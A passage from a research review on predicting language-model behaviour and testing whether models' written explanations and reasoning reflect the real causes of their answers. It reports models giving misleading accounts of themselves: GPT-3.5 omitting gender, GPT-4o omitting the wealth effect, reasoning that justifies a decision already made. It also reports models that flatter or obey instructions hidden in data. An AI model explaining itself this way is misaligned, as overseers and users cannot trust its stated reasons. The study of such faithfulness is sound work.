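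The heads were useful only in some cases, though. The training settings alone, such as the number of layers, predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the heads. But for a combination of settings that the researchers had held out, the settings scored 0.54 and the heads 0.73. Both methods also need many similar networks to learn from, which nobody has for the largest language models.

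Simple predictors are hard to beat in language models too:

- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares ways to predict when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. A probe scored 0.76 and a measure of the model's uncertainty 0.73, a difference that could easily be chance.
- In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe beat a classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the number and length of sentences, but by less than the margin set in advance.
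- *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes a method that never looks inside the model. It puts about 50 follow-up questions to the model and predicts performance from the probability of a "yes" to each.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants must predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem would also solve variants of it, for example with different numbers. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on confidence during reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied by several points between runs, but they clearly leave room for a method that identifies how the model solved the original problem.

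### Refusals, prompt edits and further training

Other researchers have tried to predict more than correctness. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, studied six behaviours, including refusal, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in data, in four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped each model after every sentence of its reasoning and had it continue from that point ten times to measure how likely the behaviour was. Small differences in wording could change that likelihood. In one example, the model went on to comply 70% of the time after beginning "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after "Alright, so I need to".

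Linear probes on the activations predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64–91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behaviour. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse, so recognising a refusal is different from predicting one. These predictions didn't require a causal account of the models, but the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and ordinary probes tend to fail on inputs that differ more from their training data.

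*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict how editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and had it estimate whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Neither it nor two other predictor models did better when they could also use any of three tools that describe a model's activations.

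The tools usually detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching because a predictor that could intervene might simply approximate the experiment. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to find causes, but it does not show whether a tested causal account would have helped.

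There is less evidence about the effects of further training. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used a fast approximation to activation patching to find the components that matter for each task. Training a model on one task could make it worse at another when the two tasks relied on many of the same components. The layers that changed most during training were mostly not the ones where these components were concentrated, so measuring how much each layer changed would not have identified them. A developer could check for overlap before training to see which tasks are at risk, but this would not show which answers will change.

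## Explanations in words: tests on models and on their users

Most people who use an AI system never look at its activations. To learn why it did something, they read an explanation in words, often one the system wrote. Such an explanation contains causal claims, so researchers can test whether those claims are true. They can also test whether reading it helps people predict what the system will do.

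### How people choose which cause to mention

A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but people say that lightning caused the fire. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) studies how people choose which cause to name. This is different from working out what affects what, since someone can know that the fire also needed oxygen and still name only the lightning.

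Which cause people cite depends partly on the contrast they have in mind. Oxygen doesn't explain why a forest burned today and not yesterday, because it was there on both days. People also tend to pick abnormal causes, and causes that would still have made a difference in slightly different circumstances. Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, calls these causes "portable". Knowing them helps you predict and prevent other fires.

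Quillien and Lucas's counterfactual effect size model turns these tendencies into a calculation. Suppose Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first box has one green ball and nine black ones, and the second has four blue balls and six black ones. She wins only if she draws both a green ball and a blue ball, and she does. The model calculates how much each ball caused her to win.

1. Imagine many ways the game could have gone. For each box, keep the actual draw with probability s, and otherwise draw again at random. The value of s that best fitted people's judgments was 0.73.
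2. In these imagined games, Alice draws the green ball with probability g = 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757, and the blue ball with probability b = 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.838.
3. Work out how strongly each draw correlates with winning. For the green ball, the correlation is

√( b(1 − g) / (1 − gb) ) = √( 0.838 × 0.243 / 0.366 ) = 0.75

For the blue ball, we swap g and b and get 0.58. The model therefore gives more credit to the green ball, which was the less likely draw. (A correlation is enough here because nothing affects both the draws and the result. In other cases, the model uses the average effect of an intervention.)

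If either ball were enough to win, the correlations would be 0.36 for green and 0.46 for blue, so the more likely draw would get more credit. People's judgments reverse in the same way, which means they don't simply prefer unusual causes.

The model also predicted two new results in a game where a player draws from three urns, in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls are coloured, and needs two coloured balls to win. When the player drew three coloured balls, people gave the most credit to the 50% urn (6.5 out of 9, against 5.5 for the 5% urn and 5.1 for the 95% urn). When the player drew a black ball from the 95% urn and still won, people gave more credit to the 5% urn than to the 50% urn. In another experiment, a rival model based on whether each cause was necessary and sufficient fitted the data slightly better, so the exact formula is still unsettled.

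A good explanation leaves out most of the causes. This makes an AI system's explanations harder to test, because leaving out a factor doesn't always mean denying that it mattered.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills and ages but never their gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the woman 70% of the time, although she was now the 54-year-old. If gender made no difference, the model should have kept favouring the 26-year-old.

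Their full method works like this:

1. Another language model lists the factors in a question and rewrites the question with one factor changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
3. The researchers measure how much each change shifts the answers. If an answer has probability p before the change and p′ after it, the effect is the sum of p′ × ln(p′/p) over all the answers.
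4. They also measure how often the explanations cite each factor.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the citation rates.

For the nursing candidates, swapping the genders has an effect of 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. A factor that makes no difference has an effect of 0.

The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical exams:

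| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, these scores are very uncertain. GPT-4o's score for social bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86, so the ranking of the models means little.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with the measurements. Asked which man is incompetent, GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help. GPT-4o's explanation was misleading because it left out the effect of mentioning wealth, which probably came from its training to avoid stereotypes rather than from prejudice.

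Changing one factor at a time can also make a good explanation look bad. Suppose a patient has two symptoms, either of which is enough for the diagnosis. Removing one doesn't change the diagnosis, so an explanation that cites both will look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with correlated factors and suggest changing several at once.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do change more than one factor, and they judge explanations by how much they improve predictions. A model makes a yes-or-no judgment about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. Five other language models then predict what it will conclude about a similar case that differs in one or two features. They do this with and without the explanation, and the score is

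(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has removed 30% of the errors.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. They helped most with diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

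Mayne and colleagues also argue that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, because a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The difference was consistent but small, at about 2 to 4 percentage points. The other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so another capable model could have supplied most of the helpful information without access to the first one's workings.

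### Does written reasoning produce the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model processes this text when it produces the answer, so the text can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. But the model may have settled on an answer before it started writing. That early decision would then be a common cause of the reasoning and the final answer.

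The obvious test is to compare a model's answers with and without reasoning, but models may reason even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to show no working, and a third of the time the models answered at length anyway. For a stricter comparison, the researchers also began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. For the most accurate of the 36 models studied, reasoning improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on the usual comparison and 16.0 on the stricter one, so the usual comparison can make reasoning look much less useful than it is.

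Tests can also overstate how much a model's reasoning affects its decisions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), cutting a model's reasoning short changed many of its decisions about whether to intervene, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Some of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format. After the researchers controlled for this, the content of the reasoning still had a modest effect.

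There is also evidence that models sometimes decide before they write out their reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe that could sometimes predict whether a model would call an external tool before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the task, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. However, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which describes similar experiments, warns that pushing activations may partly bias the choice of the final words directly, in which case the experiment wouldn't show that the model had decided early.

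In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models typically move from temporary guesses to a stable answer well before they stop writing, often in a single step. Stopping them at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how each step in a model's reasoning affected its answer. They stopped the model after each step, had it continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first time, its chance of reaching the original answer didn't change. The second time, it found a sign error and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Few steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Nearly every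 response to hard competition problems had at least one such step, but many responses to easier problems had none.

These figures don't show that the other steps were useless. If a model always multiplies 3 by 60 at a certain point, it will redo the multiplication when it continues after that step is removed, so the step scores zero even if the answer depends on it.

The same problem affects another of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With reasoning mode on, 61% of a small model's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step, up from 24% with it off. They infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to respond. But the continuations used to measure this include all the later reasoning, so the figures only show that the model reliably gets to the right answer once it has reasoned.

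Even when a model's reasoning produces its answer, the reasoning can leave out a cause of that answer. Matton and colleagues tested models for social bias and found that the reasoning the models wrote before answering omitted factors that changed their answers.

Readers also have trouble identifying the steps that matter. Du and colleagues found that capable language models did this better than a simple baseline but far from perfectly. In a related test, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the reasoning of two models on simple maths problems and asked which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if it were removed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

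This result shows that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but they may still understand how the argument supports its conclusion. In one example, the later sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. One of the four options states this distance, but the right answer is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Removing that remark changes how the model starts its next sentence, while removing the stated distance makes no difference because the model could still find it in the original problem.

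### Explanations that satisfy and explanations that help

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of causal explanations on users, with encouraging results. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* describes how they explained the behaviour of a program that had learned to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They drew a causal graph of the game by hand and had a computer learn its rules while the program trained. To explain an action, their method followed the arrows from the action to the goal. To explain why the program hadn't done something else, it compared the chains of causes for the two actions and mentioned only the differences. One such explanation was that the program built supply depots instead of barracks because it needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

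The researchers divided 120 people into four equal groups. Everyone watched clips of the game, and three of the groups also got explanations. They then predicted the program's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a right answer and 1 for "I don't know":

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 9.0 |
| Causal, with extra detail | 10.2 |
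| Causal | 10.9 |

Someone who always said "I don't know" would score 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. People given the simpler causal explanations predicted significantly better than those given no explanation or the list of variables. People given the detailed version did not, perhaps because it was too much to take in. People also found the simpler causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the list, but they didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher, and their trust in the program didn't change significantly.

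The graph in this study represented the game, not the inside of the program. An explanation can therefore help people predict a system without describing how it works internally.

Research on automated driving has also used other tests. In *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022), Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues generated explanations of a simulated car's behaviour in two scenarios and compared them with existing explanations of the same behaviour. This comparison can test whether the method finds the expected causes, but not whether the explanations would benefit passengers. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), Gyevnar and colleagues had one group explain what cars were doing and another group judge the explanations. Their finding that people attribute purposes to cars is useful for designing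 explanations. The ratings can show which explanations people prefer, but not whether someone who likes an explanation could predict the car's next move.

A satisfying explanation can do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2021 study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's decisions, including wrong ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting how a program would classify images. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews studies in which explanations increased trust in chatbots but had no effect on trust in some recommendation and news systems.

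A model's explanation can raise users' confidence in their predictions about the model much more than it raises their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. The participants predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

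That is about 14 more right answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. People always saw the explanation second, so any real improvement might have come from thinking about the question twice. Their comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. But sometimes a plausible but irrelevant detail made people abandon a correct prediction.

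Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions of this kind. The explanations helped the models far more, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger one. The models could decline to make a prediction, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often. A language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, so the improvement they found may not carry over to people.
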